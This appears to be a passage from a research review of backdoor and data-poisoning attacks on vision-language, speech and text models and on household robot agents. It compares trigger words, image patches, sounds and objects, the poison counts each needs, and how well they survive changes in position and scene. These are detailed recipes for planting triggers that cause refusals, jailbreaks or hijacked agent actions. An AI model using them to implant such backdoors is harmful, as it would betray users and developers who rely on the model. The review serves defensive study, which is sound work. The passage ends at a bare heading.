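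The strongest image trigger replaced the user's picture with one fixed image. After 200 examples, it worked at least 98.9% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 79.1% to 100% on Qwen2.5-VL. This trigger is identical in every example, and the picture contains nothing else. But because it removes the user's picture, it can't produce behaviours that depend on that picture, such as substitution.

The model's score on clean questions doesn't clearly show whether it has learned a trigger. LLaVA-1.5's score fell from 76.7 before fine-tuning to between 75.1 and 75.3 after it, for every trigger with 200 examples. The drop was about the same whether or not the model learned the trigger, so fine-tuning itself probably caused it.

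### Why a word dominates a patch

*BackdoorVLM* shows that a trigger combining a word in the question with a patch in the picture usually doesn't need both parts to activate. The researchers trained both models on 200 examples containing the rare word and the patch together, then tested each part separately.

| Behaviour | LLaVA-1.5, word only | LLaVA-1.5, patch only | LLaVA-1.5, both | Qwen2.5-VL, word only | Qwen2.5-VL, patch only | Qwen2.5-VL, both |
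|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 100% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Injection | 99.3% | 0% | 99.2% | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Jailbreak | 99.9% | 0% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 3.6% | 99.6% |
| Substitution | 74.2% | 0% | 77.5% | 29.8% | 5.7% | 38.8% |
| Hijack | 98.7% | 0% | 98.7% | 97.9% | 0% | 98.5% |

Adding the patch to the word changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, except on substitution. In effect, the 200 combined examples had taught the model a text trigger. Typing the word would activate the backdoor with any picture, and a safety test that used only the patch would miss it.

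This is probably because the word leaves the model little to learn from the patch. Each correction is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the current probability of the attacker's answer, so the corrections become tiny once the word alone makes that answer almost certain.

A simplified calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the word provides a signal of strength *w* and the patch a signal of strength *v*, and the model's score for refusing is

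score = s₀ + a·w + b·v

Here s₀ is the score without a trigger, and *a* and *b* are weights that start at zero. Each step increases *a* in proportion to (1 − p)·w and *b* in proportion to (1 − p)·v, so the weights grow in the ratio *w* to *v*. Each weight multiplies its own signal, so the word and the patch contribute to the score in the ratio w² to v².

If the word's signal is five times as strong as the patch's, it contributes 25 times as much to the score. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, and training raises the probability of refusal from 0.1% to 99.9% when both triggers are present, the word alone then gives a 99.8% chance of refusal and the patch alone gives 0.17%. Further training barely strengthens the patch, because 1 − *p* is now only 0.001. The patch could produce the same score without the word, but it would take 26 times as much accumulated correction. A weak trigger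 therefore needs many examples on its own, and is barely learned when it always appears with a strong one.

Real models are far more complicated, and the researchers did not measure the size of these corrections. The zeros in the table are also weaker evidence than they look, because with 200 examples LLaVA-1.5 failed to learn the patch as a trigger for refusal even when it was the only trigger. Its failure in the combined attack therefore doesn't prove that the word interfered.

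A longer experiment provides better evidence because it used up to five passes through the training data, compared with two in the main tests, still with 200 poisoned examples. When the patch was the only trigger, its success rate rose quickly over the first few passes for behaviours that mainly concern wording. When the model was trained on the word and patch together, the pair reached nearly 100% on almost every behaviour after one pass, but the patch alone stayed near zero throughout. The model could therefore learn the patch from 200 examples, but did not when the word was also present.

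The substitution results also fit this explanation. The patch helped most there, because the word alone was far from certain to produce a substitution and so left larger corrections for the patch. Another combined attack used an image patch designed to resemble the target concept. On LLaVA-1.5, it produced substitutions 22.6% of the time with the word alone, 9.7% with the patch alone and 36.4% with both. Adding counterexamples that contain only one of the two triggers makes the word alone less effective, but the word usually remains more effective than the patch.

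### The behaviour, the training length and the parts trained

Substitution was the hardest behaviour for text triggers to produce. With 200 examples, the ordinary-looking sentence produced it 53.1% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 18.2% on Qwen2.5-VL, although the same sentence produced refusals every time on both models. More data helped the image triggers, but none of the three exceeded 77.8% with 1,000 examples.

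The behaviours differ in how much the model has to learn. Refusal and injection each need one fixed piece of text, and the jailbroken answers all begin with the same few words. For a substitution, the model has to recognise a car, describe the rest of the scene correctly and change one word in the right place. The training data also contained clean examples about cars, which taught the model to keep using the correct word when the trigger was absent.

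How hard a behaviour is to implant also depends on the trigger. A word activated the hijack 98.4% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 after 200 examples, but a patch activated it only 65.4% of the time after 1,000. A poison count measured for a refusal backdoor may therefore be much too low for another behaviour, even with the same trigger.

Extra passes through the data can partly replace extra examples. Five passes through 200 examples give 1,000 exposures, compared with 400 in the main experiment. But the extra passes did not make the patch reliable for behaviours that depend on the picture's content, and too much training reduced the model's performance on clean inputs.

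The parts of the model that the developer trains matter as well. *BackdoorVLM* compared several choices for LLaVA-1.5 using the patch and 1,000 poisoned examples. Refusal worked at least 99.3% of the time whether the researchers trained the vision encoder, the language model or both. The other behaviours were more sensitive:

| Parts trained | Injection | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
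| Vision encoder only | 86.8% | 41.4% | 85.6% |
| Language model only | 91.6% | 64.0% | 45.7% |
| Language model and projection layer | 95.5% | 64.8% | 59.5% |
| All three parts | 100% | 77.1% | 98.4% |

The encoder seems to matter most for the hijack, which changes what the model reports seeing. A trainable encoder could learn to produce similar vectors for every picture that contains the patch. Substitution depends more on word choice, and training the language model helped it more.

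LoRA trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When it was applied to the language model and projection layer, the success rate was 82.3% for substitution and 93.6% for the hijack, both well above the rates from fully training those parts. When it was applied to the whole model, the hijack rate was 99.9% but the substitution rate was 21.1%, and the model made 12.8% of substitutions without the trigger. Training fewer parameters therefore does not dependably protect against backdoors.

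Small differences in these figures mean little, because the benchmark reports what appears to be the same experiment twice, with different results. In both cases, the experiment used the patch and 1,000 examples, and trained the language model and projection layer. The hijack worked 59.5% of the time in one result and 65.4% in the other, while substitution worked 64.8% and 71.7% of the time.

Controlling the training did not clearly help the attacker either. BadVision, which trains the vision encoder in its own way, scored 52.7% on the hijack, compared with 85.6% for ordinary encoder training. BadToken, which adds terms to the loss, matched ordinary LoRA training on refusal and did equally poorly on substitution. The researchers caution that each method may need its own settings, so these comparisons may not show either attack at its best.

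### Triggers in sound

Models that take speech as input can learn triggers from how a recording sounds as well as from what someone says. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, tested this on Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. They trained the models to refuse harmful spoken requests unless the recording had a particular acoustic feature: a changed speaking speed, an emotional tone, background noise, an accent or a changed volume.

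The researchers put the trigger in 5% of the training examples from AudioSafe, their dataset of harmful requests. AudioSafe has 2,000 entries in total, so at most 100 examples were poisoned. They also added 1,000 ordinary helpful conversations, so the poisoned share of all the training data was below 5%.

The next table averages results over the three models. It also shows how often the models failed to refuse harmful requests that lacked the trigger, which is roughly the false triggering rate. The researchers used AdvBench, a separate set of harmful requests, to test whether the backdoors carried over.

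| Trigger | AudioSafe, with trigger | AudioSafe, without | AdvBench, with trigger | AdvBench, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100% | 0% | 99.4% | 2.0% |
| Emotional tone | 100% | 0.7% | 98.0% | 1.6% |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 0.7% | 99.0% | 0.6% |
| Accent | 51.1% | 1.1% | 53.0% | 45.3% |
| Volume | 4.9% | 10.4% | 6.7% | 29.7% |

Speed and emotional tone were effective and precise. Emotional tone needed the least data, succeeding more than 90% of the time on all three models at a poisoning rate of 3%, or at most 60 examples. This result may overstate how easily a model learns natural emotion, because Lin and colleagues describe the trigger as a quiet signal added to the recording, which makes it similar to background noise.

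With an accent as the trigger, the models failed to refuse about half the requests in both AudioSafe and AdvBench. On AudioSafe, the accent caused most of these failures, because the models almost always refused without it. On AdvBench, they failed to refuse 45.3% of requests even without the accent, so it added less than eight percentage points. The accent's success rate also varied widely by model. On AudioSafe, it was 78.2% for MiniCPM-o, 40.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 34.3% for Qwen2-Audio.

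Volume changes rarely worked as a trigger. Their success rate on AudioSafe never exceeded 6.2% for any model or poisoning rate, and on AdvBench it reached 11.9% on Qwen2-Audio. Lin and colleagues conclude that these models are inherently robust to volume changes, but they used at most 100 poisoned examples, which is too few to support that claim. The image patch in the vision experiments also seemed useless with 200 examples, yet it was reliable for refusal with 1,000. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier attacks on small speech classifiers that used slight volume changes as triggers. Volume is clearly a poor trigger when data is scarce, but these models might still learn it from more examples.

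Distinct everyday sounds also work as triggers with little data. In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) fine-tuned the smallest version of Whisper, a speech recogniser, for a hypothetical voice-controlled vehicle. Their triggers were a finger snap, a car horn, a hydraulic lift and two versions of a forklift's reversing alarm. Each trigger made the model transcribe a command nobody had spoken, such as an instruction to turn left.

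One study poisoned 0.5% to 5% of a training set of 1,700 recordings, or 8 to 85 examples, and repeated every combination of sound, command and poisoning rate five times. At 5%, all the sounds worked about 90% of the time when they came before or after speech. Neither the length of the sound nor the length of the command had a clear effect.

The hydraulic lift was much less reliable when played alone, barely reaching 60%. Bartolini and colleagues suggest that it was too similar to the industrial background noise in their clean data, which they had paired with empty transcriptions. If so, the model had learned to ignore similar sounds. A trigger's strength therefore depends partly on the rest of the training data, and the same sound might need fewer examples in a dataset recorded in a quiet office.

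*You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes earlier attacks triggered by even more natural signals, including imitations of birdsong and footsteps and, in one case, the acoustics of a particular room. Most work of this kind studied small classifiers that recognise single words or speakers, so its poison counts may not apply to models that hold conversations.

The low counts for sound also come from small datasets. Eighty-five examples were 5% of the Whisper data, whereas 200 were 1% of the data in the vision experiments. In text-only models the count matters much more than the share, but neither audio study tested whether that holds for sound by varying the amount of clean data.

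### Can an image activate a trigger learned from text?

In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors using text alone, then activated them through pictures without changing the model again. This seems to conflict with the dominance of text, which suggests that an image can do little to activate a backdoor learned from words. However, the two findings concern different kinds of image.

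The attack exploits how most vision-language models process the image and the text as one sequence of vectors. A backdoor that responds to the vector of a trigger word may also respond to the same vector when it comes from the image. An image that produces this vector could then replace the word.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models on 200 clean prompts and 200 copies of them containing a trigger. They repeated this for each combination of four behaviours and four text triggers, producing 208 backdoored models. In most tests, they inserted the trigger's vectors directly into the positions reserved for the image, usually 10% of them, instead of altering a picture. These tests show what the language model would do if an image could produce those vectors.

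The results varied widely. With a plain black picture and a one-word refusal trigger, inserting the vectors raised refusals from 2% to 97.5% on the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 3.5% to 4% on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna. Triggers of several words usually transferred less well. The largest reported improvement, 330% over the original trigger, seems to come from a case in which the text trigger worked on only 18.5% of photographs and the inserted vectors worked on 80%.

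The researchers also altered real photographs, using the model's parameters to search for small pixel changes that would reproduce the trigger's vectors. They tested 100 photographs on each of eight backdoored models. The search succeeded for all 100 photographs on one model, 83 on another, 48 on a third, 4 on each of two others, and none on the remaining three. Some of the successes may not have involved the backdoor, because a simpler search for any pixel changes that led to the attacker's output succeeded for 24, 71 and 100 photographs on three of the models.

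Results from Llama 3.2, which has a different design, support the proposed mechanism. The model keeps image vectors out of the text sequence, and its language model uses them through separate layers. Inserting the trigger's vectors among the image vectors had no effect on photographs, even when trigger vectors filled 90% of the positions. Two of the refusal triggers still worked every time as text.

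Wang and colleagues' findings are therefore compatible with those of *BackdoorVLM*. In the combined attack, the model could have learned the patch, an arbitrary pattern, from the poisoned examples, but it mostly did not. The altered photographs contained no pattern from training. The attacker made them afterwards to imitate the word that the model had learned. If anything, their success is further evidence that the backdoor depends on the word's vector.

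On at least some models, an attacker who has the model's parameters and knows the text trigger can make photographs that activate the backdoor without having poisoned any training images. Removing the trigger word from users' messages would therefore not fully protect such a model. An attacker who can only poison the training data, and never obtains the finished model, cannot make such photographs and still needs enough poisoned images for the model to learn a visual trigger.

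Text-only poisoning can also leave a backdoor that activates on pictures without the trigger. One 14-billion-parameter InternVL-3 model refused 2% of text prompts that lacked the trigger, but when the researchers asked it to describe ordinary photographs, it refused every time, with or without the trigger. Its training had included no pictures, so it had no clean examples of answering normally when shown one.

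## Will the trigger work in places and scenes the training data did not show?

A trigger can fail when it moves, looks different or appears in an unfamiliar kind of scene. In one set of image classifiers, moving a patch by two or three pixels cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. In a vision-language model fine-tuned on repainted pictures, a patch worked less than a fifth as often as usual on ordinary photographs, while a pattern blended over the whole picture worked nearly as often as usual. Varying the trigger during training can prevent such failures, but it may require more poisoned examples.

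A trigger can vary in position, appearance and surroundings. Position is where the trigger sits in the input, such as the corner of a picture or the end of a sentence. Appearance is how it looks, sounds or reads. Surroundings are everything else in the input, including the style of the picture, the room or the rest of the text. Researchers can change one of these at a time with a digital patch, but all three usually change together with a physical object. For example, as a robot approaches a vase that serves as the trigger, the vase looks larger, shifts across the frame and passes in front of different backgrounds.

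### Moving the trigger

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. A quarter of the training pictures had a three-by-three-pixel square in the bottom right corner and a false label. The backdoor worked on every test picture when the square was in that corner, but was much less reliable when the square moved slightly. Flipping the picture from left to right moved the square to the bottom left corner and cut the success rate to about 1%. A different backdoor with a symmetrical trigger still worked after the flip, so flipping does not disable every backdoor.

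This can happen because the rules "respond to the square" and "respond to the square in this corner" fit the poisoned examples equally well, and no clean example shows a square elsewhere. Anything that all the poisoned examples share can therefore become part of the trigger the model learns, whether or not the attacker intended it.

This experiment may exaggerate how fragile a patch would be in a data-only attack. Li and colleagues randomly shifted each picture before adding the square, so the square always covered the same pixels. A data-only attacker supplies pictures that already contain the square. If the developer's software then randomly crops or flips them, as is common in training image classifiers, the square moves too, and the model trains on it in several positions.

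Li and colleagues also tested varied positions directly by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned pictures during training, without changing the poisoning rate. The backdoor then worked on 100% of test pictures, including flipped and shrunken ones. The researchers transformed the clean training pictures in the same way, because otherwise the black borders left by shrinking might also have become a trigger.

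The improvement held only for roughly the range of movement and resizing in the training pictures. Those pictures had been shrunk by at most four pixels, and the success rate fell steeply when the test pictures were shrunk further.

Varying the trigger also seemed to make the attack less successful when fewer pictures were poisoned. One attack kept the correct labels and poisoned only a quarter of one class, or about 2.5% of all training pictures. Adding random transformations lowered its success rate on unaltered test pictures from 95.6% to 86.0% in one classifier and from 98.7% to 96.4% in the other. The rate kept falling as the researchers widened the range of transformations. They concluded that a more varied trigger needs more poisoned pictures, which is plausible, but they did not test this by adding more.

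### Position in text

Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller (2024), in *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models*, ran a similar test with words. They fine-tuned a small language model (80 million parameters) to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative. They added the phrase "tell me seriously" to 181 positive reviews (5% of the positive reviews and 2.6% of all training reviews) and kept the correct answer for each. They counted the attack as successful if the phrase made the model judge a negative review as positive.

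The table gives the success rate for each combination of positions in training and testing.

| Position in training | Tested at the end | Tested at the start | Tested at random positions | Tested after the tenth word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% | 67.9% | 35.2% | 42.1% |
| Start | 91.6% | 93.2% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Random | 69.9% | 68.5% | 63.8% | 67.2% |
| After the tenth word | 96.6% | 95.7% | 83.0% | 84.9% |

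When the trigger phrase appeared only at the end of training reviews, it worked less than half as often in the middle of a review as at the end. Placing it at random positions during training made it about equally effective everywhere, but never very reliable. Surprisingly, always placing it after the tenth word worked better than random placement at all four test positions.

Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the phrase is harder to learn when it interrupts a sentence. When they moved each phrase to the next sentence boundary, success with random placement rose from 63.8% to 97.4%. However, the training set, SST2, consists mostly of single sentences, so the next boundary is usually the end of the review. The second experiment may therefore have mostly retested the end position, which was already the most effective.

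Results on IMDB, a set of longer, full-length film reviews, support this reading. The same random-boundary method succeeded only 23.1% of the time, while a phrase placed at the end in both training and testing succeeded 72.9% of the time. Avoiding broken sentences was not enough to make random placement reliable.

### Position in a robot's view

The trigger's position seemed to matter much less in *BadVLA* (2025), which describes an attack on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that controls a robot arm. The attacker controls the training, which has two stages. The first makes the model's internal features for pictures with the trigger very different from those for clean pictures, and the second trains the rest of the model on clean data. The attack aims only to make the robot fail, so it doesn't need to produce any particular movement.

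The researchers tested patches covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the picture, placed in the centre, top left and bottom right. The smallest patch was somewhat less effective. Success was high in all three positions, and they conclude that the trigger's effectiveness does not depend on its location.

That conclusion requires moving the patch after training. The researchers' discussion of the test doesn't make clear whether they moved it or trained a separate model for each position. Separate models would show only that OpenVLA can learn a patch in any of the three positions. Even if they did move the patch, the result might not apply to an attacker who can only poison the data and so can't add a training stage that separates the features.

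### Changing how the trigger looks or reads

In Li and colleagues' classifiers, dimming the grey pixels of the square sharply reduced its success rate, but brightening them made no difference. The researchers then tested changes to the whole picture, using a square with stronger contrast. Its success rate stayed at 100% when they altered the hue, contrast, brightness or saturation, and even when they added enough random noise to cut accuracy on clean pictures to 36.4%.

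The contrast between the square and its background may therefore matter more than the square's exact colours. Changes to the whole picture largely preserve that contrast, whereas dimming only the square reduces it. This explanation is tentative because the two tests used differently coloured squares and Li and colleagues did not measure contrast.

*BadVLA* reports similar resistance to noise and image compression. Under the strongest noise, the average attack success rate fell from 98.8% to 94.1%, but apparently only because noise made the robot worse at its ordinary tasks. The robot still seems to have failed every time the trigger appeared. The attack success rate is the loss of task success caused by the trigger, multiplied by the share of normal performance that the model keeps without it. On one group of tasks, the robot succeeded 90% of the time in noise without the trigger, compared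 with 95% for a model with no backdoor. Dividing 90 by 95 gives 94.7%, exactly the attack success rate for that group. The other groups follow the same pattern.

Shortening a text trigger lowered the attack's success rate more than replacing one of its words with a synonym. When Raghuram and colleagues used only "seriously" from their three-word phrase, the rate fell from 99.2% to 20.9%. The single word had little effect, since a model fine-tuned without poisoned data made the same error on 9.9% of reviews containing the full phrase.

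A second backdoor used the phrase "Give your honest opinion." Replacing "honest" with "truthful" or "sincere" still gave success rates of 93% to 100% on four sets of reviews. "Candid" gave 95.6% on one set and 67% to 74% on the other three. The researchers suggest that the model represents these words in similar ways, so a backdoor triggered by one can also be triggered by the others.

This tolerance makes a trigger more robust but less precise. An ordinary user who asks for a "sincere opinion" could activate the backdoor by accident, and a filter that removes only the original phrase would miss the variants. Triggers vary in tolerance, and Souly and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests rarely responded to a similar but incorrect phrase. A test for false triggering therefore needs inputs that resemble the trigger as well as inputs that don't.

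### Changing the style of the picture

An attacker often can't know what the user's pictures will look like. To study this, Liang and colleagues used an image generator to restyle training pictures, making one Expressionist set and one Realist set. They fine-tuned OpenFlamingo on each set with a poisoning rate of 5% and tested it on photographs from two standard collections, COCO and Flickr30K. They ran this test on only the six of their ten attacks that use visual triggers, with "banana" as the target output.

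They summarise each result with a score for how much of the attack's success carries over. The published formula has its sign reversed, so it would give a perfect score to any attack that became weaker. With the sign corrected, it simplifies to

G = min(1, S(user) / S(reference))

Here S(user) is the success rate on the user's photographs. A score of 0.2 means a fifth of the reference success remains, and the score can't exceed 1 even if the attack improves. This version reproduces the reported values.

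The reference rate is probably the success rate after training on the original pictures, although Liang and colleagues describe it as the success rate on the attacker's data. The rate after training on the original pictures would be the same in both comparisons, and the reported scores imply nearly the same reference rate for both styles, about 54% on COCO for one of the attacks.

The table shows success on COCO and the score averaged over both collections.

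| Trigger | COCO success, Expressionism training | COCO success, Realism training | Average score, Expressionism | Average score, Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 7.7% | 14.3% | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Pattern blended over the whole picture | 99.2% | 98.4% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Low-frequency pattern | 51.5% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| Slight warping of the picture | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Pattern generated for each picture | 32.7% | 7.5% | 0.39 | 0.16 |
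| Pattern optimised for the model | 97.4% | 39.9% | 1.00 | 0.54 |

The model's ordinary ability transferred much better than most of the triggers did. Its captioning score on COCO was between 82 and 84 after training on restyled pictures, compared with about 87 after training on the originals. An attacker who checked only the captions would see little sign that the trigger had stopped working.

The patch and the blended pattern are both fixed images that don't depend on the picture or the model, yet they gave opposite results, so simplicity alone doesn't make a trigger carry over to new settings. Liang and colleagues conclude that a trigger should also be distinctive, but they don't measure distinctiveness separately from success. The two triggers also differ in size, since only the blended pattern covers the whole picture.

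The style of the training pictures clearly matters, but the experiment doesn't explain why results were generally weaker after Realism training than after Expressionism training. The researchers attribute the difference to a greater mismatch between the Realism pictures and the originals, but their measurements give this little support. They compared how closely pictures and captions matched before and after restyling, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. Both styles scored about 0.60. The patch was also an exception, since it did slightly better after Realism training.

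### How a few ordinary pictures can restore the patch

Liang and colleagues next mixed restyled pictures with original ones. The patch stayed highly effective until restyled pictures made up about 90% of the data. It did worse with 90% Realism pictures than with 98% Expressionism pictures, so the turning point depended on the style. The patch can therefore work on photographs, and it failed because the training pictures were almost all in another style.

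The trigger may work in ordinary pictures even if the training data contains few of them. Suppose a dataset has 20,000 examples, of which 90% are restyled and 5% are poisoned. If the poison is spread evenly, 900 of the 1,000 poisoned pictures are restyled and 100 are originals. Those 100 might be enough to teach the model that the patch also matters in ordinary pictures. Alternatively, the 1,900 clean originals might help by showing the model what ordinary pictures look like without the patch.

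These explanations have different consequences for a data-only attacker. Developers often combine data from many sources, so an attacker's restyled pictures may be mixed with thousands of clean photographs from elsewhere. If clean photographs are enough, the trigger could work on photographs even though the attacker poisoned only restyled pictures. If the model must be trained on photographs with the patch, the attacker would have to supply some. To test this, researchers would need to poison only the restyled pictures and vary the number of clean originals.

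### Competition between the trigger and the scene

Liang and colleagues explain the results as a competition: the trigger pushes the model towards the attacker's answer, the rest of the picture pushes it towards an ordinary caption, and the backdoor works when the trigger's influence is stronger. They say the blended pattern does well because it suppresses the scene's influence as well as adding its own. Their attention maps show that, on photographs, the model still pays some attention to the patch but focuses more on other parts of the picture.

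Suppose the model chooses between only two answers, and the log-odds of the attacker's answer equal the trigger's strength *T* minus the scene's strength *S*. The figures in this example are invented.

| Trigger and picture | T | S | Chance of the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on a restyled picture | 8 | 4 | 98% |
| Patch on a photograph | 6 | 9 | 5% |
| Blended pattern on a restyled picture | 8 | 4 | 98% |
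| Blended pattern on a photograph | 8 | 5 | 95% |

The patch fails on the photograph mainly because the scene becomes stronger, though the patch also becomes somewhat weaker. The blended pattern partly hides the scene, so *S* rises less. Both triggers look equally reliable on the training style, where the attacker would normally test them. The example shows why a small shift in either strength can turn a reliable trigger into one that rarely works.

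The direct evidence for this explanation is limited. Liang and colleagues measured how strongly pictures and text were associated for clean and triggered inputs, but in a different test, which varied the length of the training answers. The four attacks they measured included neither the patch nor the blended pattern. Attacks generally became more successful when the association fell more for clean inputs than for triggered ones. That fits with competition, but it doesn't show that competition caused the difference between the patch and the blended pattern.

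The researchers also designed a new trigger, a yellow oval placed over parts of the picture that strongly influence the answer. Its average score across three models and both styles was 0.682, compared with 0.318 for the patch. These averages don't match the individual scores in the same table, which average 0.61 and 0.27, but the improvement is about the same size either way. The new attack changed both the trigger's shape and its location, so the comparison can't show how much the location contributed.

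The benefit also depended on the model. On OpenFlamingo and Otter, the new trigger kept between 77% and 82% of its success. On BLIP-2 it kept only 21% and 26%. The ordinary patch did far better on BLIP-2 in one of the two styles, scoring 0.94, but it scored 0.01 in the other. The table with these results appears to swap the labels for the two styles, because its OpenFlamingo results match the opposite styles in the main experiment. If so, the 0.94 belongs to Expressionism. The 0.94 could also be an error, because it is far above BLIP-2's other scores for small triggers.

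### Unfamiliar text around a trigger

Text triggers can also fail when the wording around them changes. Liang and colleagues shortened or expanded the questions in the training data, then tested the model on ordinary questions. Triggers made of rare symbols still worked well, but a trigger based on a change in writing style did not. The style trigger depends on the wording of the whole question, so rewriting the questions can disturb it, while a rare symbol stays the same whatever words surround it.

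Raghuram and colleagues tested their backdoors on types of review that the model hadn't seen in fine-tuning. The model had learned the trigger "tell me seriously" only from short film reviews.

| Position in training and testing | Short film reviews | Full-length film reviews | Restaurant reviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End | 99.2% | 72.9% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Start | 93.2% | 67.1% | 59.9% | 83.4% |
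| After the tenth word | 84.9% | 40.6% | 38.4% | 33.6% |
| Random | 63.8% | 16.8% | 13.1% | 16.2% |

The triggers that were least reliable on familiar reviews also lost the largest share of their success on new ones. Random placement kept at most about a quarter of its success. A trigger that works fairly often on familiar inputs may therefore hardly work on others. However, the reviews also differed in length, and a phrase in the middle of a longer review had more text around it that could weaken its effect.

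Raghuram and colleagues suggest that the model learned the phrase together with words common in the short film reviews, so that those words in effect became part of the trigger. They offer this to explain why later training on clean restaurant reviews weakened the backdoor much less on short film reviews than elsewhere, but they don't identify any such words.

Other backdoors in the same study carried over almost perfectly. One model was trained on film and restaurant reviews with the trigger "Give your honest opinion" at the end. Its success rate was at least 99.98% on all four types of review tested, including product reviews, which were not in the training data. This model had learned from two kinds of review instead of one, but it also had a different trigger and more poisoned examples, so the added variety may not be the only cause of the improvement.

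The trigger carried over with far fewer poisoned examples when those examples had wrong answers. The researchers report 100% success on all four types with 20 such examples. The exact poisoning rate is unclear, because their figure of 0.2% implies a pool of 10,000 reviews, considerably smaller than the training sets they list. Still, the result suggests that a strongly trained text trigger can work on text far outside the kind it was trained on.

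### Objects in simulated homes

Zhan and colleagues tested triggers that vary in all three ways. Their agents use a vision-language model to choose actions in simulated homes based on what they currently see. The trigger was a knife in one simulator and a vase in another. The researchers placed each object in many locations, so the agents saw it from different angles and distances.

| | Knife, training | Knife, testing | Vase, training | Vase, testing |
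|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes containing the trigger | 6 | 7 | 12 | 10 |
| Placements of the trigger | 16 | 18 | 33 | 26 |
| Combinations of scene, placement and task | 112 | 100 | 231 | 100 |

Both training sets contained an average of seven combinations for each placement. None of the test combinations appeared in training, but some of the test scenes appeared there with different tasks. The main results therefore don't isolate how well the trigger works in a new place. In both training and the main tests, the objects appeared only where someone might expect them, such as a knife on a kitchen table.

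The researchers then placed knives in a bathroom, a garden, a supermarket, a garage and a hallway. Across 27 tasks in these five scenes, they report that the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time. No whole number out of 27 gives that percentage, but 24 out of 26 does. If that was the count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 98%, assuming the tasks are independent. Tasks within the same scene probably aren't independent, which would make the range wider.

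The figure also measures only whether the agent began the attacker's plan. An agent can react to the knife and still fail to pick it up or carry it to the sofa. The researchers trained the backdoor with their full method, which includes paired pictures with and without the trigger, so the result doesn't show how well a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning would work in the same scenes.

The simulator also made the knife easier to detect by drawing boxes around objects, a simplification the researchers acknowledge. Its commands can refer to objects by number and name, as in "9.refrigerator". If the agent could read such a label for the knife, the trigger was partly text, and vision-language models learn text triggers from fewer examples than small visual patterns.

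The backdoor activated less accurately in the simulator with the vase, which had no boxes. Zhan and colleagues measured accuracy with a score that penalises both missed and false activations and has a maximum of 1. Their two open models scored 0.92 and 0.95 with the knife but 0.72 and 0.87 with the vase. Most failed attacks with the vase happened because the backdoor did not activate, and the researchers say small or partly hidden vases were hard to detect. The simulators also differ in their tasks and commands, so the missing boxes may not explain the whole gap.

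The researchers show three pictures that activated the backdoor, one with only part of a vase visible and two with several different-looking vases. These are selected successes, so they show that activation is possible under such conditions but not how often it happens.

Rewording the agent's general instructions made little difference to activation. The knife backdoor's score was 0.923 with the original instructions and 0.924 after another model rewrote them. However, the rate at which the agent completed the attacker's whole task fell from 77.9% to 65.9%. The unfamiliar wording seems to have affected how well the agent carried out the plan more than whether it responded to the trigger.

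### What varied training examples contribute

Zhan and colleagues argue that varied scenes and placements expose the model to the many ways an object can look. This is a reasonable explanation for their results, but they report no comparison with an agent trained on the same amount of data with the knife in fewer places. Their experiment on the amount of poisoned data doesn't test this explanation either, because it changed the ratio of poisoned to clean examples instead of keeping that ratio fixed and changing the variety of placements.

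Another possible explanation is that the model learned to recognise knives in many settings during its earlier training, before anyone poisoned it. Fine-tuning may only need to connect that existing concept to the attacker's behaviour, in which case a few placements of the knife could be enough. The synonym results for text suggest something similar, since a backdoor trained on "honest" also responded to related words that were not in the trigger. The model has no existing concept of an arbitrary patch, so it would have to learn from the poisoned examples which changes to the patch don't matter.

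Li and colleagues tested variety more directly. With the same share of poisoned pictures, randomly transforming those pictures before training raised the attack's success on flipped pictures from about 1% to 100%. They also printed a few pictures and photographed them from different distances. The classifier trained on varied triggers gave the attacker's label for all the photographs they show, while the one trained on a fixed trigger gave the normal labels. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) explains that variety matters because a camera may record a trigger in a different place, or with a different look, than in the training data.

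Varying a trigger's position doesn't always improve it. Raghuram and colleagues found that, with 181 poisoned reviews in each case, a text trigger placed at random did worse than one always placed after the tenth word, even when the test positions were random.

The amount of poisoned data may explain why these findings differ. Li and colleagues' main attack poisoned a quarter of the data, or about 12,500 pictures if the training set kept its usual size of 50,000. That gives many examples of each variation. If 181 reviews are spread across 20 possible positions, each position gets only about nine examples. The classifier attack that poisoned about 1,250 pictures fell between these cases, with a loss of 2 to 10 percentage points. But the three experiments also differ in their models, triggers and labels, so we can't tell from them how many examples each new position requires.

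Even for image classifiers, Abad, Tajalli and Xu (2023) wrote in *SoK* that research had not yet determined which attack parameters contribute most to success. They list size, position, colour and poisoning rate among the most relevant. For vision-language models, the published poison counts often reflect several of these factors at once. The patch in *BackdoorVLM*, for example, appeared in a different place in each picture, and a patch in a fixed place might need fewer poisoned examples. However, Zhong and colleagues' white square stayed in one corner and still rarely worked.

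## Why does ordinary supervised fine-tuning produce unreliable triggers?

Supervised fine-tuning favours any rule that separates the poisoned examples from the clean ones, and the trigger is often only one of several differences between them. A model that relies on the other differences can produce the backdoor behaviour when they appear without the trigger, and can fail to produce it when the trigger appears without them. In simulated household agents, ordinary fine-tuning produced attack success rates between 32% and 69% and false triggering rates between 7% and 81%. Adding matched examples with and without the trigger and changing the loss cut false triggering to zero, but it is still unclear how much each change contributed.

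### Household agents that misfire

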